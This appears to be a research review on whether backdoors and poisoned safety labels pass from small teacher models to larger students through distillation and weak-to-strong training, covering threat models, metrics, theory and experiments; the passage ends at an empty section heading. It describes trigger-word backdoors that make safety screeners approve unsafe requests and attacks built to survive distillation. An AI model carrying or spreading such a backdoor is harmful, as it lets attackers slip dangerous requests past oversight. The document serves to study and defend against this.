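# Transfer of backdoors and poisoned safety behavior from weak teacher models to strong students

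## What a teacher, a student and a backdoor are

Developers of language models often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Suppose a company wants a large model to screen the requests people send to its chatbot. Labeling a hundred thousand requests by hand would cost too much, so the company has a small, cheap model label each request as safe or unsafe and trains the large model on those labels. The small model came from a public download site, where an attacker had tampered with it so that it labels any request containing a certain rare word as safe. Its other labels are mostly right. The large model may learn to make the same exception for the rare word.

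Training pushes the large model to match its labels, including the false approvals. But if the rare word never appears in the hundred thousand requests, the labels contain no examples of the exception. If it appears only a few times, a large model that can already recognize a dangerous request might treat those approvals as noise. The large model could also learn something the attacker did not intend, such as approving requests that contain any odd word or becoming slightly more permissive with all requests.

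### The training signal

The screening model learns from labels. A label can be a single category or a soft label, which gives a probability for each category (70% unsafe, 30% safe). For models that write text, training a student to reproduce what a teacher does is usually called distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek as an example of this common practice. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller Qwen and Llama models.

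A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Text distillation uses only the tokens drawn. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains to predict those answers. Logit distillation uses the whole list of probabilities at every position. If T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v, training typically reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence

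D(T‖S) = Σ T(v) · log [T(v) / S(v)],

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they move apart. Some methods go further and match the two models' internal activations, which requires access to the teacher's weights.

Whether a student trains on the teacher's text or on its probabilities matters a good deal for hidden behavior. Suppose a teacher begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 95% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time, and a particular word in the prompt raises the chance of "Sure" to 4%. The teacher's text will nearly always begin with "Sorry" with or without that word, so a student in text distillation gets almost no information about the difference. Logit distillation trains the student directly on the shift from 1% to 4%, even if the data contains no harmful sentences.

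In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt, the teacher computes its token probabilities at each point of that answer, and an update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*). The divergence is reversed, D(S‖T), so the heaviest penalty falls on tokens that the student favors and the teacher does not. The advantage of this method is that the student trains on the kinds of sentences it will produce in use. It also appeals to attackers, because a harmful preference can reach the student without anyone supplying a harmful answer.

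Students sometimes pick up a teacher's trait from data with no evident connection to it, such as lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. According to Mansurov and colleagues' summary of the original experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. A small teacher and a large student start from different base models.

Training methods also differ in how much of the student they change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Many experimenters use LoRA because it takes less compute, but it can change the outcome of a poisoning experiment. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*,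 found that standard poisoning attacks succeeded far less often under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Most distillation runs from a large teacher to a small student, because the point is to get a cheaper model. The screening company instead used a small teacher to train a large student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this direction at OpenAI as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A teacher that is smaller or less capable than its student is a weak supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels outperforms the supervisor.

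Their procedure begins with a small pretrained model, which they fine-tune on correct labels. That model then labels a fresh set of examples, and they fine-tune a large pretrained model on its labels. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its score is the ceiling. From the three scores they compute the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

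If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if all its training labels had been correct.

PGR could stay at zero, because the student is trained to imitate its supervisor and could simply copy the errors too. Burns and colleagues argue that the student can do better because a strong model already has good internal representations of the task from pretraining, and weak labels need only bring them out. Their students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, though by widely varying margins. PGR also depends on the training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters with a student of 4 billion on a task of judging chat replies. Two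 of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23; a team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days. But one of the agents' best methods brought no clear gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure.

A high PGR is no evidence that the student is free of a backdoor. The measure averages over a test set, and if the attacker's rare word doesn't occur in that set, students with and without the backdoor can get the same score.

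### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is a planted behavior that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The trigger may be a rare word, a phrase, a combination of common words or a topic. The planted behavior need not be dangerous. Fu and colleagues planted harmful answers in some teachers, but in others they planted a preference for a certain entity, a style of language or a fixed wrong label. Several groups plant a refusal of ordinary requests, which is safe to study, though chat models already refuse such requests readily.

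A backdoored model behaves unsafely only when the trigger is present, so it passes an ordinary safety test. A model with a general loss of safety answers harmful requests with or without the trigger, and will fail the same test. The two are easy to confuse after distillation, because distillation can weaken safety training even without an attacker. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled an untampered Llama teacher of 8 billion parameters into a Llama student of 3 billion. The student gave harmful responses to about 10% of harmful requests, and to about 20% when the distillation data consisted of mathematics problems.

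Measuring a backdoor requires two rates. The attack success rate is how often the planted behavior appears when the trigger is present, and the false trigger rate is how often it appears when the trigger is absent. The conditional gap is the first minus the second.

If a student complies with 80 of 100 harmful requests when the trigger is inserted, its attack success rate is 80%, which on its own would suggest that the backdoor transferred. But if it also complies with 80 without the trigger, the conditional gap is zero. The student is unsafe, but the trigger has no effect on it and gives the attacker no access that other users lack. Something similar happened when De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 teacher into a Mistral student, both with 7 billion parameters. The teacher produced harmful answers 98.1% of the time with the trigger and 4.0% without it. The student did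 so 20.7% of the time with the trigger and 21.1% without it.

The conditional gap has a blind spot of its own, which Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, make visible. They trained Qwen teachers of 3 billion parameters to refuse whenever a short meaningless string stood at the end of a request. The teachers refused 99.5% of requests with the string and 0.3% without it, a conditional gap of more than 99 percentage points. Yet they also refused 99.0% of requests that ended in some other meaningless string of the same length. The teachers had learned to refuse at odd endings in general. Selectivity captures this:

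selectivity = rate with the exact trigger − average rate with similar control strings

For these teachers, selectivity was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A selectivity near zero can also mean that little transferred, so it has to be read alongside the underlying rates. When Sumit and colleagues placed the trigger at random positions instead, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen students refused 16% of requests with the trigger and 19% of requests with a control string.

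These rates depend on what each paper counts as the behavior. Sumit and colleagues count only replies that open with the exact planted refusal, while Mansurov and colleagues have another language model judge whether a reply is a refusal in any wording. A difference of a few points between papers may come only from how they count.

### What the attacker controls

Experiments on backdoor transfer also differ in how much power they give the attacker, and the difference decides much of the result.

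The strongest attacker controls the whole training run. Zhao and colleagues use a small poisoned model to backdoor a larger one. They assume the victim lacks the computing power to train a model and outsources the training to the attacker, who then chooses the data, the loss and the teacher, and can train the student directly on poisoned examples.

A more limited attacker controls the teacher and some of the prompts. In Fu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publishes a backdoored teacher, perhaps with a companion dataset in which a few prompts contain the trigger. The user runs the training and the attacker supplies no responses, so the backdoor can reach the student only through what the teacher writes or predicts. Trigger exposure is the share of the student's training prompts that contain the trigger.

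De Muri and colleagues assume the attacker controls only the teacher. The user picks the prompts and runs the distillation, so the attacker can at most guess which public datasets the user will pick and design the trigger around them.

Results from one of these situations do not carry over to another, because the student gets different evidence of the link between trigger and behavior. Sumit and colleagues varied the share of training prompts that contained the trigger and kept the rest of the set-up fixed. With the trigger at the end of the request in 5% of the prompts, their Qwen students reached a selectivity of 0.51. With the trigger in none of the prompts, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every model family they tried, so someone who saw only that result would think the teacher was harmless.

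A student may learn a backdoor from the training data rather than from its teacher. A no-teacher control tests for this by training a student on the same prompts without the teacher. Sumit and colleagues paired the clean prompts with responses written by people, and the triggered prompts with the planted refusal. Their 1-billion-parameter Llama students learned a trigger at the end of the request almost as selectively from this data (0.89) as from a backdoored 3-billion-parameter teacher (0.91). So when an attacker controls the whole run, a near-perfect success rate alone doesn't show how much of that success came from the teacher. Poisoned data can even backdoor a student whose teacher is clean, as Ma (2025) showed for image classifiers in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*.

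The screening company trains on messages from the public, so the person who tampered with the small model can also add the rare word to the training data by opening an account and typing it. The company might overlook this and assume that the attacker controls only the teacher, since it collected the requests itself.

### Distillation as a cure and as a carrier

Backdoor researchers first studied distillation as a way to remove backdoors. In *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, Yoshida and Fujino (2020) distilled a backdoored image classifier on clean, unlabeled images. Clean images do not activate the backdoor, so the student learned only the normal behavior and performed as well as a model that had never had a backdoor. A year later, in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a teacher whose backdoor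 survives distillation. They simulated the victim's distillation with a stand-in student and adjusted the trigger and teacher together until the backdoor carried over. Average success rates were 95.9% on handwritten digits, 94.8% on small photographs and 90.2% on traffic signs. De Muri and colleagues point out that the attack assumes the attacker knows the student's exact training data. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes a variant in which the backdoor is dormant in the teacher, so an inspection would miss it, and becomes active only in the student.

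Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023, separately from the research on backdoors, and the two lines of work overlap only partly. In the main experiments of Fu, Mansurov, Sumit and De Muri and their colleagues, the student is no larger than the teacher. The pairs range from models of equal size to a teacher of 32 billion parameters with a student of 8 billion. A student larger than its teacher has more knowledge with which to override a strange label, but also more capacity to memorize a rare exception. Experiments on smaller students cannot show which effect is stronger.

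## Theory: which of a weak teacher's errors a stronger student copies

For simple models, one can prove whether a stronger student will override its teacher's false approvals or memorize them. In the simplest case, the student copies the part of an error it can represent and drops the rest, regardless of their sizes.

### The projection result

Suppose the screening models give each request a score, where 1 means unsafe and 0 means safe. Write f(x) for the correct score of request x, g(x) for the teacher's score and e(x) = g(x) − f(x) for the teacher's error. For any function h, let ‖h‖² be the average of h(x)² over all requests. The teacher's mean squared error is then ‖e‖².

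The student is a pretrained network with fixed weights, plus a final linear layer that training adjusts. The network turns each request into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of them. Let V be the set of all functions the student can produce this way. Training with squared loss on unlimited teacher-labeled inputs finds the function in V closest to the teacher's function g, called the projection of g onto V. If we picture functions as points in space, V is a flat plane and the projection is the point on it directly beneath g.

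Every function splits into a part inside V and a part at right angles to V, so f = f_in + f_out and e = e_in + e_out. (Two functions are at right angles when their product averages to zero.) The projection keeps only the inside parts, so the trained student computes f_in + e_in. It differs from the correct function by e_in − f_out. Those two pieces are at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

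teacher's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖f_out‖²

The student copies all of e_in but none of e_out. It also has an error of ‖f_out‖², which would remain even if it were trained on correct labels. Its total error is therefore lower than its teacher's exactly when ‖e_out‖² is larger than ‖f_out‖².

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this identity and uses it to show that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its student's. In one example, two teachers have the same average squared error of 5, made up of a component of 4 and a component of 1, one inside V and the other outside. The student's own error floor, ‖f_out‖², is 2. If the larger component lies outside V, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it lies inside, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the teacher's.

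An earlier result covers more kinds of student. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the trained student's scores and the teacher's. If the student can represent the correct function, then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The proof requires only that V is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members. Call the trained student s. Expanding the square gives

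‖g − f‖² = ‖s − f‖² + ‖g − s‖² + 2 · average of (f − s)(s − g).

Because V is convex, moving s a small step toward f keeps it inside V. The step cannot bring s closer to g, because s was already the closest point in V to g. The last average must therefore be zero or positive, and dropping it leaves the inequality. When V is a flat plane, a step in the opposite direction also stays inside V, so the average must be zero and the gain equals the misfit exactly.

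In Charikar and colleagues' synthetic tests, 2-layer networks taught 8-layer students, and the gain matched the misfit almost exactly across 100 tasks. The same was true for predictions of molecular properties, with 2-layer teachers and a 12-layer student. But when the researchers cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks of 2,000 examples to 5 tasks of 250, the 2-layer networks ended up with the better representations, and the larger students did worse than their teachers. "Strong" in this theory means having the better representation, which a larger model may not have.

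### A worked example with a trigger

This example and its numbers are invented for this report. Two percent of the screening company's requests contain the attacker's rare word. All of these requests are unsafe, so their correct score is 1, but the teacher scores them 0. An error of 1 on 2% of requests adds 0.02 to the teacher's mean squared error. Scattered errors on the other 98% add 0.18, for a total of 0.20.

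Suppose the student can represent both the correct function and the function that equals 1 on requests with the rare word and 0 elsewhere, and that the scattered mistakes lie entirely outside V. Then e_in is the trigger error, e_out is the scattered noise and f_out is zero. The student's error is 0.02, compared with the teacher's 0.20. A student trained on correct labels would have an error of 0, so the performance gap recovered is 0.9. Yet the student gives every triggered request a score of 0, as the teacher does. Its attack success rate is 100% and its false trigger rate is zero.

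Training has removed the errors that might have made the company distrust the teacher and kept the one that the attacker planted.

If the trigger function instead lies entirely outside V, the student drops that error as well. The overlap can also be partial. For example, the student's representation might register that a request contains an odd word but not which one, so the student must give all such requests the same score. Suppose odd words appear in 10% of requests, including the 2% with the attacker's word, and all of these requests are unsafe. The teacher scores the fifth with the attacker's word 0 and the rest 1 on average, so the best single score is 0.8.

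With a cutoff of 0.5, the student still flags all of these requests, so the attack fails, but the student has become slightly more lenient toward all odd words. If the attacker's word appeared in more than half of the odd-word requests, their common score would fall below 0.5 and the student would approve them all, so selectivity would still be zero.

In the last case, no training input contains the rare word, so the false approvals do not affect the average loss that training minimizes. If a component of the representation is active only when the rare word is present, its weight is never updated, so it stays at zero if it started there. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a broader version of this limit. In linear regression on m teacher-labeled examples, the solution with the smallest weights lies in an m-dimensional subspace, so the student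 cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. A feature that is zero in all m examples lies outside that subspace.

This fits the near-zero selectivity that Sumit and colleagues measured when no prompt contained the trigger, although their students were smaller than their teachers. However, the argument does not cover the case where the rare word also activates components that ordinary requests use. The student's response to the word then depends on weights learned from those requests, so the teacher's errors on ordinary inputs can affect how the student responds to triggered ones.

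Taken literally, the projection result has no middle ground between these cases. With unlimited data, the student would copy a false approval that occurs in one request in a million as completely as one that occurs in 2%. Trigger exposure starts to matter by degrees once training stops early or penalizes large weights. Ridge regression, for instance, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Let the rare word appear in a share p of inputs and activate a single feature with strength a. Considering that feature alone, the student reproduces this fraction of the trigger error:

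p·a² / (p·a² + λ)

With p = 0.02, a = 1 and λ = 0.02, the student copies half of the error. If the pretrained network responds ten times as strongly to the word (a = 10), the student copies 99% of it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that in high-dimensional linear regression, the student similarly copies the teacher's error along directions the student has learned and strongly dampens it along the others. So the student may fail to copy an error tied to a rare word that it represents weakly, while it copies an error tied to an equally rare word that it represents strongly.

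### Errors that nobody planted

Teachers can also be wrong about rare inputs without an attacker. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so an image classifier may rely partly on the background. Such a classifier does worse on the minority group of photographs with unusual backgrounds. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what a student learns from such a teacher.

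In this model, core features such as the animal's shape determine the correct label, and group features indicate whether the background is typical. The teacher and student can both represent the correct function, but the teacher's representation mixes the core features with more group features than the student's does. The teacher trains on a limited number of noisy labeled examples, of which a share η_ℓ belongs to the minority. It then labels a second set of inputs for the student, with a minority share of η_u.

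The formulas simplify when the two models encode the group features in unrelated ways, the test set is half minority and teacher-labeled data are plentiful. Up to a common factor, the errors are

teacher: p_T + (½ − η_ℓ)² · m

student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² · m

Here p_T is at least 2 and grows with the number of group features in the teacher's representation, and m measures how far apart the two groups lie. When the teacher's and student's data have the same minority share, the student's last term vanishes and the student always improves on its teacher. If the teacher's data is 40% minority and the student's is 10%, the teacher's error is p_T + 0.01m and the student's is 1 + 0.09m. The student is then worse than its teacher once m exceeds 12.5 · (p_T − 1), and more teacher-labeled data cannot fix this.

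Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets. They froze five pretrained image networks, trained only the final layers and assigned the roles of teacher and student by accuracy, not by size. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data increased the gain. When the teacher had trained on data with at most 5% minority images, the gain was positive if the student's data had the same share and shrank as they became more balanced. (Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which retrains the student on the labels it is most confident about.)

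A planted trigger resembles a minority background in that both are rare features on which the teacher is unreliable. Good average performance can hide the teacher's errors on either, and the damage to the student depends on how often the feature occurs in the student's data. But the errors have different causes. The teacher in this model makes mistakes on the minority because its labeled sample is small. Its labels are correct apart from random noise, and Liu and colleagues prove that it would learn the correct function with unlimited labeled data. A backdoored teacher learned from consistently false labels on triggered inputs, so more of the same data would only reinforce its error.

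With spurious correlations, the student usually gains most when its data have about the same minority share as the teacher's. But with a planted trigger, matching the teacher's share of triggered inputs would give the student the examples that carry the backdoor.

### Why agreement between teachers is weak evidence

The company might hope to find the inherited errors by comparing several teachers. Li and Cai extend the projection result to this case. Give teacher j a weight w_j, let the weights add up to 1, and train the student on the weighted average of the teachers' scores. The errors average in the same way, so

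student's error = ‖w₁·e₁,in + w₂·e₂,in + …‖² + ‖f_out‖².

A student copies only the part of its teacher's error that lies inside V. Li and Cai give an example in which the less accurate of two teachers therefore produces the better student. Let a be a function inside V and b a function at right angles to V, each with an average square of 1, and suppose the student can represent the correct function. Teacher 1 has the error a + b, so its mean squared error is 2. Teacher 2 has the error 2b, so its mean squared error is 4. A student of teacher 1 copies a and ends up with a mean squared error of 1, while a student of teacher 2 makes no errors because 2b has no part inside V.

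To choose well, the company would have to know which errors lie inside V, and no amount of unlabeled data can settle this. Adding any function h to the correct answer and subtracting h from every teacher's error leaves every teacher's scores unchanged, along with the students trained on those scores and every disagreement among the models.

Li and Cai make the problem concrete with two imaginary worlds. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. The scores in both worlds are

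teacher 1: 2u + z + v

teacher 2: −2u + z − v

In world A the correct function is ½u + v, and in world B it is −½u − v. The mean squared errors are as follows.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training on teacher 1 makes the student worse in world A and better in world B. The best mixture gives teacher 1 a weight of 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Since every model behaves identically in the two worlds, any method without correct labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of them about whether teacher 1 helps. The misfit doesn't show whether teacher 1 helps either, because it is 1 for teacher 1 in both worlds, while the gain is −1 in world A and 3 in world B. The inequality of Charikar and colleagues does not apply, because the student cannot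 represent the correct function.

Even when the student can represent the correct function, the misfit measures only how much of the teacher's error the student dropped (0.18 in the worked example), not how much remains (0.02).

Comparing two teachers reveals only the difference between their errors, since g₁ − g₂ = e₁ − e₂, and any error they share cancels out. If the company fine-tunes two screening models from the same tampered download, both may approve requests with the rare word, and averaging their labels does not reduce that error. If only one model has the backdoor, the two will disagree about triggered requests, but someone would still have to find such a request and determine which model is right. Combining teachers can therefore help as a defense only insofar as their errors differ.

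A sample of correct labels would fill the gap in principle, but Li and Cai point out that a random sample may miss rare inputs. If a trigger appears in a share p of inputs, a random sample of n inputs misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 100 misses a trigger that appears in 2% of inputs 13% of the time. If the trigger appears in one input out of 10,000, even a sample of 1,000 misses it 90% of the time.

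### From average error to backdoors in fine-tuned networks

Most of these theorems bound an average over all inputs, which only loosely constrains the error on rare ones. If a student's mean squared error is E and triggered inputs make up a share p of all inputs, its mean squared error on triggered inputs can be as large as E/p. An error of 0.5 on every triggered request would be enough to reach the cutoff in the screening example, and ruling that out requires E to be below 0.25p. For a trigger that appears in one request out of 10,000, E must be below 0.000025.

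Recent theory mostly gives sharper results about the student's average error. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, identify conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. That is a large improvement, but even this smaller error could include a planted error that affects few enough inputs.

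*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the response to a trigger separately from accuracy on clean data. It studies linear classifiers trained directly on poisoned examples, without a teacher. In these classifiers, clean accuracy keeps rising as the trigger in the training data gets stronger, but attack success peaks and then declines. The trigger has the most effect along directions in which clean data vary least, because clean examples do little to counteract it there. A theory of backdoor transfer would have to extend this kind of analysis to students trained on a weak teacher's labels.

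Developers rarely train language models with squared loss, but this is a smaller obstacle. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit inequality to other measures of distance and to classification with many categories. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the proof to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both papers still assume convexity, which holds when training adjusts only the last layer. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's version, the student minimizes D(S‖T), as in on-policy distillation.

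The assumption of a fixed representation is harder to give up. Li and Cai's theory covers only linear students, and all their experiments are synthetic. When developers fine-tune a whole network, the set V changes during training. A student that at first cannot tell the attacker's word from other odd words may learn to do so, because separating them reduces the loss. According to the projection result, the student should drop the backdoor, but a fine-tuned student could still acquire it. Zhao and colleagues offer an information-bottleneck argument for their own attack on fine-tuned language models, but it is not a comparable theorem about which errors survive.

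Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study networks whose representations change during training. They train two-layer networks on a task with an easy component and a hard one, updating the first layer with a single step of gradient descent. The teacher learns only the easy component. The student already has the hard component from pretraining and learns the easy one from the teacher's labels. A rule that links one word to one label may well behave like an easy component, in which case a student would learn it quickly while keeping its other abilities. Moniri and Hassani also warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard component. A safety model could lose some of its own ability to recognize dangerous requests this way, whether or not the requests contain a trigger.

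## Experiments with weak labels and flawed but unpoisoned supervisors

The projection result predicts that a student copies the errors it can represent and drops the others. Burns and colleagues tested something close to this in large language models, using supervisors that were weak but had no backdoor. All their models came from the GPT-4 family, and OpenAI gives the sizes only as relative pretraining compute, which spanned seven orders of magnitude.

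### How often students copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured imitation as agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that is always right would agree with it on 70% of inputs. If they agree on 85%, the student must share the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 15% of inputs. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. This held for language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer).

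Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on inputs that the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit its training labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

Part of this trend is unsurprising because the language tasks had only two possible answers. A student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor is therefore right, so lower agreement on those inputs means higher accuracy, and larger models are more accurate to begin with. The result mostly suggests that large students keep correct answers they could already produce, and it is only weak evidence that they are bad at learning arbitrary exceptions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly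 attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge. For example, a student with 60% accuracy might learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%, because each has knowledge the other lacks. Such knowledge could protect a student against a backdoor that approves obviously dangerous requests. It would help less against a planted preference for some company or product, where pretraining supplies no correct answer.

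Students also imitated their supervisors more as training went on. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. Testing an early checkpoint for a backdoor could therefore miss a rule that the student learns later.

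To discourage imitation, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which strengthens the student's own answers even where they contradict the labels. In simplified form, the student minimizes

(1 − α) · H(supervisor's label, student) + α · H(student's own answer, student).

H is cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting labels. The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to a definite label, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly on examples the supervisor got wrong. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

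The formula also suggests how a false label on a triggered request would affect the student. The two terms act like a single label that is a weighted average of the supervisor's answer and the student's. Suppose the supervisor labels the request safe and the student currently classifies it as unsafe. If α is 0.6, the loss pulls the student's probability of "unsafe" toward 60%, so the student continues to flag the request. If α is 0.4, the loss pulls the probability toward 40%. Once it drops below 50%, the student's answer changes to "safe" and both terms reinforce the backdoor. The confidence loss can therefore preserve a correct answer only if the student still gives that answer when the loss takes effect.

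Three generic ways of limiting what a student learns (stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA) brought no significant improvement in these experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that LoRA weakens standard poisoning attacks, but it apparently does little against the ordinary errors of a weak supervisor.

### Errors chosen by the experimenters

Burns and colleagues came closest to poisoned labels in experiments where they chose the supervisor's errors themselves. In one, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized GPT-4-family model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all of the supervisor's answers. The student barely improved on the supervisor. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, and a student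 trained on these was much more accurate than the labels.

A third version combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the noise but kept the reproducible errors. The projection result predicts this outcome.

They also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. Some sets had errors on random examples, others on the longest or shortest inputs, and others on the examples where a strong model was least confident or most confidently correct. Student performance varied widely between these sets. Students began to fit errors on the longest inputs much sooner than they fit the errors of a real weak model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

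Labels that are wrong whenever the input is long resemble a backdoor in that a simple feature of the input determines where the supervisor errs. But the errors are far more common than in a typical backdoor. A supervisor with 70% accuracy would mislabel the longest 30% of inputs. The experiment also compared overall performance and agreement, and did not measure students' answers on long and short inputs separately. Doing so would have given something like a conditional gap.

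In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, so that the student could imitate the supervisor by reading it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. Large students can evidently imitate a weak supervisor almost perfectly when the input contains an easy enough cue. A trigger word is also an easy cue, but it predicts the label in only a small part of the data, whereas the supervisor's answer did so in every example.

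### Safety labels and other properties

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, then trained GPT-2 medium (about 350 million) on its labels. The dataset contained 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, so the student recovered about 18% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, both the supervisor and the student miss an unsafe prompt.

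Ye and colleagues also trained several supervisors on random resamples of the data and combined their labels by voting. This raised the supervisor's score to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisor improved slightly more than the student. Since all the supervisors started from the same pretrained model, they probably shared many errors that voting could not remove.

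In a second task, the models had to continue a text without using toxic language. The average toxicity score was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. The usual formula, which measures the share recovered, gives a PGR of 0.63.

A supervisor can pass on other properties besides accuracy. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, used models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with a supervisor of 14 million parameters and a student of 410 million. They tested four properties:

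- Fairness: whether the model predicts a high income equally often for men and women in US census data.
- Robustness to style: accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English.
- Robustness to attack: accuracy on inputs that an adversary has altered to cause mistakes.
- Privacy: how rarely the model reproduces text from the emails it trained on.

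For each property, they compared ordinary training with training that used an extra term to encourage the property, either in the supervisor alone or in both models. The table shows the cases in which the student did better than its supervisor and the ceiling model did better than the student.

| Extra term used in | Fairness | Robustness to style | Robustness to attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
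| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A "no" result can still involve substantial transfer. With ordinary training, the student was about as unfair as its supervisor. When only the supervisor had fairness training, the student also became fairer, although its own loss did not reward fairness. In both cases, the student's bias followed its labels. This is the study's most relevant result for backdoors, because the flaw depends on a simple feature of the input that a larger model can easily represent.

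Some robustness to attack also transferred from the supervisor to the student. The extra term raised the supervisor's accuracy on altered inputs from 71% to 78%. The student also improved but did not surpass the supervisor's accuracy. On robustness to style, the student scored 75% and the supervisor 72% when only the supervisor had the extra term.

The privacy results differed because privacy depends on what each model memorizes from its own training data. With ordinary training, the supervisor reproduced 18% of the email text in the test and the student reproduced 45%. Privacy training for the supervisor lowered its own rate to 14% but the student's only to 44%. The student's rate fell to 26% only when the student also had privacy training.

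Pawelczyk and colleagues repeated the experiments using supervisors with 14 and 70 million parameters and students with 410 million and 1 billion. The results for fairness and style mostly held. But students of the 70-million-parameter supervisor no longer surpassed it in robustness to attack, even when both models had the extra term, so a better supervisor doesn't always increase the student's lead over it.

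### Flawed teachers that write text

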